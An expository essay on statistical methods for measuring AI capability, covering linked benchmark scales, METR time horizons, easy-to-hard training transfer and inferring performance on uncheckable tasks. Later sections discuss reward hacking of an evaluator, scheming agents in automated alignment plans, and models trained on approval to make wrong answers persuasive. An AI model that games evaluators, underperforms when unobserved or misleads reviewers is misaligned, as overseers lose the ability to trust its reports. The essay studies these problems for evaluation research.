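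Li and Lissitz (2012), in *Exploring the Full-Information Bifactor Model in Vertical Scaling With Construct Shift*, tried to handle construct shift with a model that has one general ability for all grades and a specific one for each grade. In simulations, this bifactor model recovered the general ability well and the grade-specific ones less well. The ordinary one-ability model overestimated the items' discrimination and gave less accurate estimates of pupils' abilities. Construct shift also had a large effect on its estimates of grade averages. In the dissertation behind this work, Li (2011) found that the one-ability model's estimates for individual pupils got worse as the shift increased.

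The error in grade averages is the most relevant to AI, because charts of AI progress compare successive generations of models much as school scales compare successive grades.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index that Epoch AI builds from dozens of benchmarks is a linked scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

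score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter IRT model with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so the average model had scores on only about seven of them.

Models that have taken both an older and a newer benchmark link the two on a common scale. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and 19% on FrontierMath. In log-odds, these scores are 1.27 and −1.45. If the two benchmarks had equal slopes, this model's scores would place FrontierMath 2.7 units above the mock AIME in difficulty. The fitting procedure combines all such overlaps at once, so a benchmark that every new model passes can still be placed on the scale through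 the scores of older models that did poorly on it.

The current version covers 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. A week later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

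The steeper a benchmark's slope, the less of the index it can cover. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the expected score rises from 10% to 90% over about 21 points of the index. For WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 55 points. GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by 24 points, so their expected scores could not both fall between 10% and 90% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. Comparisons that rely on steep benchmarks therefore need an intermediate link even for these two models, which were released only 15 months apart.

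The chain is least certain at its newest end. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, places short and long tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the human completion time of tasks that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

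ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The horizon, 2^(α/β), is the value of t at which p is one half.

Suppose β is 0.69, so that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with an eight-hour horizon then completes 99.6% of two-minute tasks, 89% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the data behind the chart that METR maintained until May 2026. The data covered 228 software tasks. METR typically had about four engineers attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

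The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. By early 2026, these tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

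### One curve for minutes and days

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models by fitting a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of their measures, the flexible curve also predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did.

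They see no reason why new tasks longer than the current ones should follow the same line. For tasks longer than a day, difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply. Long tasks may require more planning, besides the error correction discussed earlier.

The people who time the tasks are another source of error, because they link easy and hard tasks the way shared respondents link two ordinary tests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The check could not test whether METR's testers on harder tasks were more skilled. If they were, the times for long tasks are too short relative to the others, which compresses the upper end of the scale.

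The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the intervals for the two estimates overlap. The estimate for the full period from 2019 was about 196 days in both versions.

### How well the scales predict

The main argument for both scales is that they predict well with very few numbers. Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the benchmark scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. Their capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's horizons among models left out of the fitting, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

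These results are impressive for a single number per model, but the hidden scores were scattered at random, so a model's remaining scores usually included some on benchmarks of similar difficulty. The check is mostly evidence that the index can fill gaps in the table, and much weaker evidence that it can predict hard scores from easy ones alone. Another check has the same limit. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and the estimated rate of progress stayed close to the original, but random removal leaves both easy and hard tests in the data.

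METR's original formula gives each model its own slope β, so success can decline faster with task length for one model than for another. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one slope for all 26 models predicted hidden tasks better on 11 of the 12 measures. If ability on short tasks were largely separate from ability on long ones, separate slopes should have improved predictions.

This supports a single ability across software tasks of different lengths. The support is moderate, since giving each model its own slope may have done worse only because the slopes are hard to estimate. Weak models fail nearly all the long tasks and strong ones pass nearly all the short ones, so the results contain little information about most models' slopes.

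### Whether the units are equal

A scale can rank models correctly and still get the distances between them wrong. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so none can show whether progress is speeding up. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, but many people found the later step less impressive. The estimates for the oldest models rest on sparse data, and people's impressions are imprecise too, so it is hard to say which is wrong.

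The objection matters for claims about acceleration. According to a METR report summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as it did before. Construct shift alone could produce such a change. In the three-test chain, a developer whose models gain one unit in proof a year and none in calculation gains 0.31 units a year on test B and 0.59 on test C. The measured rate nearly doubles although the models improve at a constant speed.

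Only data can show whether this has happened to the index. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears. If newer benchmarks give more weight to those subjects than older ones did, the index will show some acceleration for that reason alone.

Converting one linked scale into another adds further assumptions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the index with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Much of this gap may come from differences between benchmark tasks and real research work, so it does not measure linking error.

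### Estimating each model from both ends

A direct test of a linked scale is to estimate each model's capability twice, once from the easy benchmarks only and once from the hard ones only. An analyst could do this for the Epoch Capabilities Index as follows:

1. Sort the benchmarks by difficulty, using scores from models that will not take part in the test, and balance the subjects in the two groups.
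2. Keep the models with several scores between 10% and 90% in each group.
3. Fit the index separately to each group.
4. Plot the two estimates against each other and fit a straight line, since each fit has its own zero and unit.
5. Compare the scatter around the line with the scatter in data simulated from a single ability.

Suppose the easy benchmarks measure a model's capability with a standard error of 2 points and the hard ones with a standard error of 3. If both measure the same ability, their estimates, converted to the same units, should typically differ by about 3.6 points (√(2² + 3²)). If they typically differ by 6 points, the part that noise does not explain is √(6² − 3.6²), or about 4.8 points. That is about a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

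The analyst should also check whether one family or generation of models lies mostly on one side of the line. A change that affects all the models equally alters the line rather than their positions relative to it, so the test cannot detect a change in units between the easy and hard ends.

Ho and colleagues used nearly this design to check whether leading developers were tuning their models to the benchmarks they reported publicly. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks those developers had reported and from benchmarks they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similar in difficulty. Splitting the benchmarks by difficulty instead would test the scale.

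As with the halves of a single test, few models would have informative scores on both the easy and the hard benchmarks. If every benchmark had a slope of 0.1 and the two groups were 30 points apart, only models within a range of about 14 points would score between 10% and 90% on both. Benchmarks of medium difficulty would have to connect the other models, but whether they can do so is the question being tested.

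For METR's scale, the analyst would compare estimates from short tasks with estimates from long ones, and the ceiling would be an even greater problem. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails only about 1.8% of half-hour tasks. The comparison is more practical for older and weaker models, or between one-hour and eight-hour tasks.

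## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

A correlation between easy and hard scores compares different models, while transfer is a change in one model after training. Either can occur without the other. Across a pool of models, knowledge of common words will correlate with knowledge of rare words, because models trained on more text learn more of both. But training one model on the definitions of common words doesn't teach it any rare ones.

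Training on easy problems can also raise scores on hard ones when the two scores are uncorrelated across models, because a fault that all models share creates no differences between them. Suppose every model in a pool leaves out the units in a third of its answers to physics problems, and a grading program marks those answers wrong. If a developer trains one model on easy problems until it always gives units, its score on hard problems will rise too.

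Researchers have reported three different results: that training on easy data works almost as well as training on hard data, that only hard data help much, and that training mainly improves performance on items about as difficult as the training data. The experiments measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

### The share of the gap recovered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether easy training data could replace hard data, which people often label wrongly. They used school science questions (ARC), high-school and college science questions from MMLU, trivia questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA), and GSM8K. Across these datasets, they measured hardness in seven ways:

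1. the school grade or level of education the question is meant for
2. an expert's rating
3. the kind of thinking required, from remembering to evaluating
4. the number of words in the question
5. the number of characters in the answer
6. the number of reasoning steps
7. how poorly several smaller language models predicted the correct answer

For each measure, they gave a model either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. In the main experiments, the "training" consisted of putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama 2 70B, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They also fine-tuned the model on 160 examples. They summarised the results as

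share of the gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U)

where E is the score on hard questions after easy examples, H is the score after hard examples, and U is the score with no examples. A result of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones, and 0% means that they did not help at all.

| Questions | Measure of hardness | Share recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | 86% to 106% |
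| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU science | High school or college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

All the estimates are high, but most of the intervals are wide. The result is convincing for school science and much less certain for questions that need several steps of reasoning.

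The share recovered fell as the difference in difficulty between the training examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, Llama 2 70B recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple examples that showed only the format of the task. Scores on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so learning the format doesn't explain the whole effect.

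Easy data can even be the better choice if hard data cost more or contain more errors. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard examples cost twice as much to collect, spending the same budget on easy examples usually gave higher scores on hard questions. On MMLU science, easy data were also better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

### Evaluators trained on easy mathematics

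Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained models to judge solutions as well as write them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. Levels 1 to 3 counted as easy and came with solutions, while levels 4 and 5 counted as hard and came only as questions.

Models that learned to write solutions from easy problems alone did nearly as well as models that learned from all five difficulty levels. On 500 test problems from all levels, a 7-billion-parameter model using the better of two sets of training solutions scored 30.0% after training on easy problems and 31.4% after training on all levels. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% and 35.4%, respectively.

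Sun and colleagues expected models that evaluate solutions to generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than models that write solutions, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They trained evaluators on easy problems, had another model write many solutions to each test problem, and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the evaluators' scores. This beat a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems.

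They found a similar benefit in programming. A model trained on introductory problems solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with one attempt. When an evaluator, also trained only on introductory problems, chose among 16 attempts, the share rose to 10.7%. A model trained on all levels solved 5.0% with one attempt.

Reinforcement learning with rewards from the evaluator helped much less on hard problems than on easy ones. In the best run, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, which implies that 23 of the 26 additional problems it solved were easy. With another training algorithm, the model scored 16.0% on hard problems when it trained only on easy questions, but 10.7% when Sun and colleagues added hard questions that only the evaluator could score. The model may have learned to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.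 The evidence that evaluators generalize to harder problems is therefore stronger for choosing among solutions than for training a model to produce better ones.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins by difficulty, using the Rasch estimates described earlier. They then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

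Gains were usually largest in the bins next to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, scores often fell below those of the original model. This happened whether the training items were easier or harder than the test items. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy items.

On ARC, training on any difficulty bin barely changed scores on the others. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately across bins, while Llama models improved in few of them.

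Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, using seven levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition mathematics and on GSM8K, and a small GPT-2 model on chess puzzles. Training at one level helped most on test problems of similar difficulty, though in chess the benefit extended further across levels.

### Three baselines

These studies made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared the gain from easy data with the gain from hard data. Kordi and colleagues compared the trained model with the original model. Ding and colleagues compared the trained model with one trained on the same amount of data of random difficulty.

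Suppose a model scores 40% on hard problems before training, 50% after easy training, 52% after hard training and 54% after mixed training. These invented scores look very different under the three comparisons:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap recovered | (50 − 40) / (52 − 40) | 83% |
| Change from the original model | 50 − 40 | +10 points |
| Difference from mixed training | 50 − 54 | −4 points |

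The first result suggests that easy data are nearly as good as hard data, and the last seems to show that training on easy data fails, but both correctly describe the same scores.

The share of the gap recovered can also be high when the gain is tiny. Suppose a model scores 60.0% before training, 60.9% after training on easy problems and 61.0% after training on hard ones. The share is 90%, but neither kind of training helped much. The share is also hard to estimate in such cases because its denominator, the gain from training on hard problems, is close to zero.

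This may be why the two studies' results on ARC seem to conflict. Hase and colleagues found that easy and hard examples were almost equally useful for training, while Kordi and colleagues found that training on any difficulty bin made little difference. Both can be true if training on hard examples would not have helped Kordi and colleagues' models either.

Kordi and colleagues left out scores on the training bin because the model had already seen those answers. Their results therefore don't include the natural value of H, which is the score of a model trained and tested on different items from the same bin. Training on a neighbouring bin could approximate it. For the hardest bin, an analyst could compare training on the easiest bin with training on the second-hardest and calculate the share of the gap recovered.

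### Distance, starting point and answer habits

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they measured difficulty by human standards and split the data into only two or three groups. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.3. If a researcher trains on the easiest 30% of items by human standards and tests on the hardest 30%, the two groups differ by only about 0.7 standard deviations in difficulty for models. The easiest and hardest of ten bins sorted by model difficulty differ by about 3.5 standard deviations.

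On that scale, an "easy-to-hard" experiment with human labels covers about the distance from the fourth bin to the seventh. A model could recover a high share over this distance and still show losses between the first bin and the tenth. Hase and colleagues' result for third-grade examples also shows that transfer declines with distance.

Distance probably isn't the whole explanation, though. One of Hase and colleagues' seven difficulty measures was based on models' predictions, and training on easy data still recovered most of the gap with that measure. But the measure came from a few small models, so it may not match the Rasch difficulties closely.

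The studies also started with different kinds of models. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which had been trained to predict text but not further trained to answer questions. On all GSM8K problems, it scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight. Eight examples can hardly teach that much mathematics, so most of this gain must have come from helping the model use abilities it already had. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, so easy examples could help less in this way.

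Fine-tuning can also make models worse for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that all the models got worse when trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, so they replaced these with correct solutions written by models. Most of the benchmarks were also small. A tenth of MuSR is only about 76 items, and a tenth of ARC is 117.

Answer habits like those in BIG-Bench Hard could also account for some of the losses. If most of the models used to estimate difficulty tend to answer "Yes", the hardest bin will contain mostly items whose correct answer is "No". Training on that bin teaches a model to answer "No", which lowers its score on the easy bin. The bins may also contain different tasks, especially in a mixed benchmark such as BIG-Bench Hard. Balancing the tasks and answers in each bin would show how much of the loss comes from difficulty itself.

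### What the 2025 result leaves standing

The experiments by Kordi and colleagues are good evidence that fine-tuning on problems from a narrow band of difficulty doesn't reliably improve a model across the whole range. They also show that a developer can't assume a model trained on hard problems still does as well on easy ones as it did before.

Kordi and colleagues' results do not show that hard training data would have been better than easy data for hard problems, because the study did not make that comparison. The results also do not challenge Sun and colleagues' main result, because Kordi and colleagues trained models to produce answers and did not train evaluators. They also did not test reinforcement learning, mixtures of difficulties, or a gradual progression from easy to hard.

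Weak transfer also doesn't prove that easy and hard items measure different abilities, since fine-tuning on one bin may teach only habits that suit that bin.

### Reinforcement learning and problems with mixed results

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If the solutions are all right or all wrong, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

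If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight attempts, the chance that a group includes both successes and failures is 99% when the model's success rate, p, is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.9, and 15% when p is 0.98 or 0.02. It is zero when the model never succeeds. The most useful training problems are therefore those the model sometimes solves.

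Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used GRPO to train models on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of a dataset, or on a random tenth. They measured difficulty by how often the original model solved each problem. The next table gives the gains on the GSM8K test set.

| Model | Gain from easiest tenth | Gain from hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 points | 34.2 points |
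| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 points | 39.4 points |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 points | 37.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 points | 40.3 points |

The Llama model started with a much lower score, so it could still learn from the easy problems. When it trained on them, 21% of steps had both right and wrong solutions, compared with 4% for Qwen3-4B. This supports the explanation that easy problems stop being useful once a model has mastered them.

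These results are weak evidence about transfer to harder problems, because the GSM8K test set has the same range of difficulty as the data from which Pikus and colleagues drew the training problems. Their only test on much harder problems used 15 questions from AIME. Given eight attempts at each question, Qwen3-4B solved five before training, five after training on easy problems and six after training on hard ones. A difference of one question is far too small to support a general conclusion.

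Harder training problems also gave better results in two other studies. *Chart-RL* (2026) reports that, on questions about charts, accuracy on easy training tasks levelled off at about 90%. Training on easy tasks lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard tasks raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%, or about six and four percentage points. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels also solved easy problems, while models trained on easier levels did poorly on hard ones.

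With reinforcement learning, however, training on easy problems can help models solve harder ones. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) used generated problems about counting, graphs and positions on a grid, sorted by how many of ten models solved each one. Qwen3-4B was trained on 100, 200 or 500 problems that were either all easy or a balanced mixture of easy, medium and hard. Training on easy problems improved performance on harder ones, but training on the mixture needed as little as a fifth of the data to achieve the same performance. The harder problems also differed in features such as the operations they required, so the mixture's advantage may come partly from its greater variety.

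*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) gives another example of upward transfer. Models trained on Rubik's Cubes with shallow scrambles also solved some cubes with deeper scrambles.

Problems can also be too hard to learn from. When a model never solves a problem, *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) gives it reformulated versions and gradually raises their difficulty. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable this way, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. But a problem that seems impossible may just be slow to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 problems that an earlier study had labelled unlearnable. Their average reward rose by about 0.03 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.11 for "learnable" problems and 0.37 for easy ones.

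Improvement on hard training problems may not extend even to other hard problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but performance on the other 293 hard problems and on a separate test set did not change.

The choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore doesn't determine whether easy or hard data are better. Under GRPO, "hard" problems help when the model already solves them sometimes. A problem in the hardest tenth of GSM8K can meet that condition and still be far easier than one that no current model can solve.

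### Bringing out a skill or teaching one

Training can raise a score by bringing out a skill the model already has or by teaching it a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats these as the ends of a range. At one end, training makes good behaviour that is already common more reliable. Further along, it makes rare but correct behaviour more common, or uses search and interaction to help the model find solutions it would otherwise almost never produce. At the far end, the model needs new information or tools.

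Hase and colleagues interpret their results as bringing out knowledge the model already had. That interpretation is hard to dispute for the experiments in which they only put examples in a prompt. Ten third-grade science questions contain almost no college physics, so if adding them to the prompt improves a model's answers to college questions, the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed.

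Researchers often test for a new skill by giving the original model many attempts at a problem. If the original model never solves a problem that the trained model solves easily, the training may have taught a new skill. This evidence is limited, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 1,024 times in a row about 36% of the time.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the clearest experiment of this kind in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The task uses rules that replace groups of letters with single letters. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and it received a reward only if the final letter was right and the format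 was valid.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the model on difficulty levels 1 to 3 and tested it on levels 1 to 5. Harder problems used the same rules but needed more steps than fit within the model's output limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 test problems at levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. If all 32 were equally hard, its chance of success per attempt was probably below about 1 in 11,000. Afterwards, 16 attempts were enough to solve such problems reliably.

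The model had learned to combine rules. For example, it could use the two rules above to replace "bae" with "a" in one step instead of two. It reused these shortcuts on new problems, including some harder than any in its training. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, and many of the resulting shortcuts were invalid. Such fine-tuning reinforces everything in a successful solution, including mistakes that didn't affect the outcome, whereas GRPO also learns from failed attempts, where those mistakes are more common.

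They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to the artificial task.

The result is strong evidence that training a model on easier problems can lead it to solve harder ones with methods it almost never used before. But the model had already learned every rule it needed. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning produces new combinations of skills only if the model already has the component skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence that models gain less from the same training if they don't already check their work or backtrack.

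Teaching a model habits such as checking and retrying before reinforcement learning can improve transfer to harder problems. *SkillFactory* (2025) tested this with Countdown, a game of combining numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained on puzzles with three numbers and were tested on puzzles with four to six. One group first learned from examples of these habits that the model itself had generated. It solved 2.8% of the harder puzzles before reinforcement learning and 25.1% after. Another group, which first learned from a stronger model's solutions, went from 11.7% to 21.2%. Scores on the harder puzzles before reinforcement learning were therefore a poor guide to which group would do better afterward.

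*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models learned to solve both longer Countdown puzzles and ones that combined operations in new ways. Length contributed to a puzzle's difficulty, but how the operations fitted together mattered most.

Whether easy training helps should therefore depend on why the hard problems are hard. If they need more familiar steps, or new combinations of skills the model already has, practice on easy problems can help. If they need facts that appear in neither the easy problems nor the model's earlier training, that practice cannot supply them. A developer could test this by training a model on one set of easy questions and testing it on four harder versions: one with rarer knowledge, one with deeper reasoning, one with more steps and one with closer wrong options. Testing the model on each version before training, after easy training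 and after training on other questions of the same hard kind would show how much easy training raises the score and what share of the gain from hard training it achieves.

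## Inferring performance on uncheckable tasks from checkable ones

In the experiments on easy-to-hard training, researchers had answer keys for the hard problems, even if they kept them from the model. Some of the work that people most want AI systems to do has no answer key, so people have to infer how well a model does it from the model's results on other tasks.

### Hard to do and hard to check

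A task can be hard to do without being hard to check, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to do | Add two three-digit numbers. | Say truthfully whether you read all of a document before summarising it. |
| Hard to do | Find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. | Judge whether a new AI system would behave safely in situations where nobody can test it. |

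Anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, even though finding them may take an enormous amount of computation. An honest reader can answer the question about the document without effort, but someone who sees only the summary can't easily tell whether the answer is true. Nearly all benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to check, however hard they are to do. For example, few people could solve a FrontierMath problem, but a program can mark the answer.

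*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, and "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for instance, without being able to define exactly what counts as one. In others, human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed with little evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether.

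Systematic errors are worse than random ones because adding reviewers doesn't remove them. If nine reviewers each judge a piece of work correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If a shared misconception leads them all to make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

### The inference that some oversight plans need

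Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI agents take over more and more of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. One generation of agents helps people study the next and estimate the probability that it is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

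People can check some of this work, such as code for an experiment. But someone also has to judge what the experiments imply about situations too dangerous to test, and people can't reliably check that judgement. The plan therefore depends on inferring that agents that do well on tasks people can grade will also do well on tasks nobody can grade. For this to hold, ability on the two kinds of task must be closely correlated, and the agents must apply their ability just as faithfully when no one can grade the result.

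The same inference appears in training. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two seem similar because both require an understanding of what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, a model can learn to predict their results perfectly without learning to detect dishonesty.

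Some people expect that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will be enough for models to do well on uncheckable ones, and models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly. Models' success at writing is therefore little evidence that ability carries over from checkable tasks to tasks that people judge badly.

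### How much error a high correlation leaves

Suppose that a set of easy tasks is checkable and a set of hard tasks is not. If ability on each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the two abilities correlate at ρ, then

θ_H = ρθ_E + √(1 − ρ²) e

where θ_E is easy ability, θ_H is hard ability, and e is a random term with a standard deviation of 1 that is unrelated to θ_E. Even if an evaluator knows a model's easy ability perfectly, the prediction of its hard ability has a typical error of √(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.965, the figure for science and non-science questions in MMLU, the error is 0.26 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.80, it is 0.60.

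These errors matter most when an overseer needs to be confident that a model is good enough. Suppose a task requires a hard ability of at least 2, which about one model in 44 has. The next table shows how high a model's easy ability must be for an overseer to be 95% confident that the model meets this requirement.

| Correlation | Typical error in hard ability | Easy ability required | Models that have it |
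|---|---|---|---|
| 0.965 | 0.26 | 2.52 | 1 in 170 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 3.02 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 3.73 | 1 in 11,000 |

At a correlation of 0.80, the overseer would have to reject nearly all the models that are good enough. The errors wouldn't average out over more uncheckable tasks, because a model whose hard ability is 0.6 standard deviations below the prediction is weaker than expected on all the hard tasks.

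The prediction is even less useful among leading models, because they differ less from each other while its typical error stays the same.

All these figures hold only if the evaluator knows the correlation. The 0.965 correlation comes from two sets of multiple-choice questions in the same format, both with answer keys. The correlation between checkable and uncheckable work may be much lower.

### Why nobody can measure the correlation

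All the tests of a single ability described earlier, from the Martin-Löf test to the two-ability model, need graded answers to both sets of items. So do linked scales, training experiments and tests for differential item functioning (DIF). These methods can't be applied to uncheckable tasks, because the answers can't be graded.

In the two-ability model, only graded answers to hard items provide information about hard ability. Without those grades, every value of ρ fits the data equally well, and any estimate repeats the analyst's initial assumption. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training: researchers can't directly measure whether a model has generalized to a task if they can't evaluate its performance on it.

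A trend in correlations across checkable problems may not extend to uncheckable ones. Suppose ability on the easiest of four levels of checkable problems correlates at 0.97 with ability on the second, 0.94 with the third and 0.91 with the fourth. Extending the line would give 0.88 for a fifth, uncheckable level. That estimate could be wrong because the trend was measured only as problems became harder to do, and problems at the fifth level are also impossible to check.

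Human approval is a poor replacement for grades. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time gets 92% approval. Another model is right only half the time, but training on reviewers' approval has made its wrong answers so persuasive that reviewers approve 95% of them too. Its approval rate is 95%, so it ranks above the more accurate model. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of training to concentrate an agent's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

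### Tasks that somebody can grade

Researchers can study the problem with tasks that an overseer can't grade but somebody else can, or that become gradable later.

One option is to test a model on research that people completed after its training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gains, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

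The result is based on a single published method, so it is weak evidence about research in general. Such tests also go out of date quickly. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had probably been trained on the paper, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the published method. Completed research also covers only questions that somebody found a way to answer, and these may differ from questions that stay unanswered.

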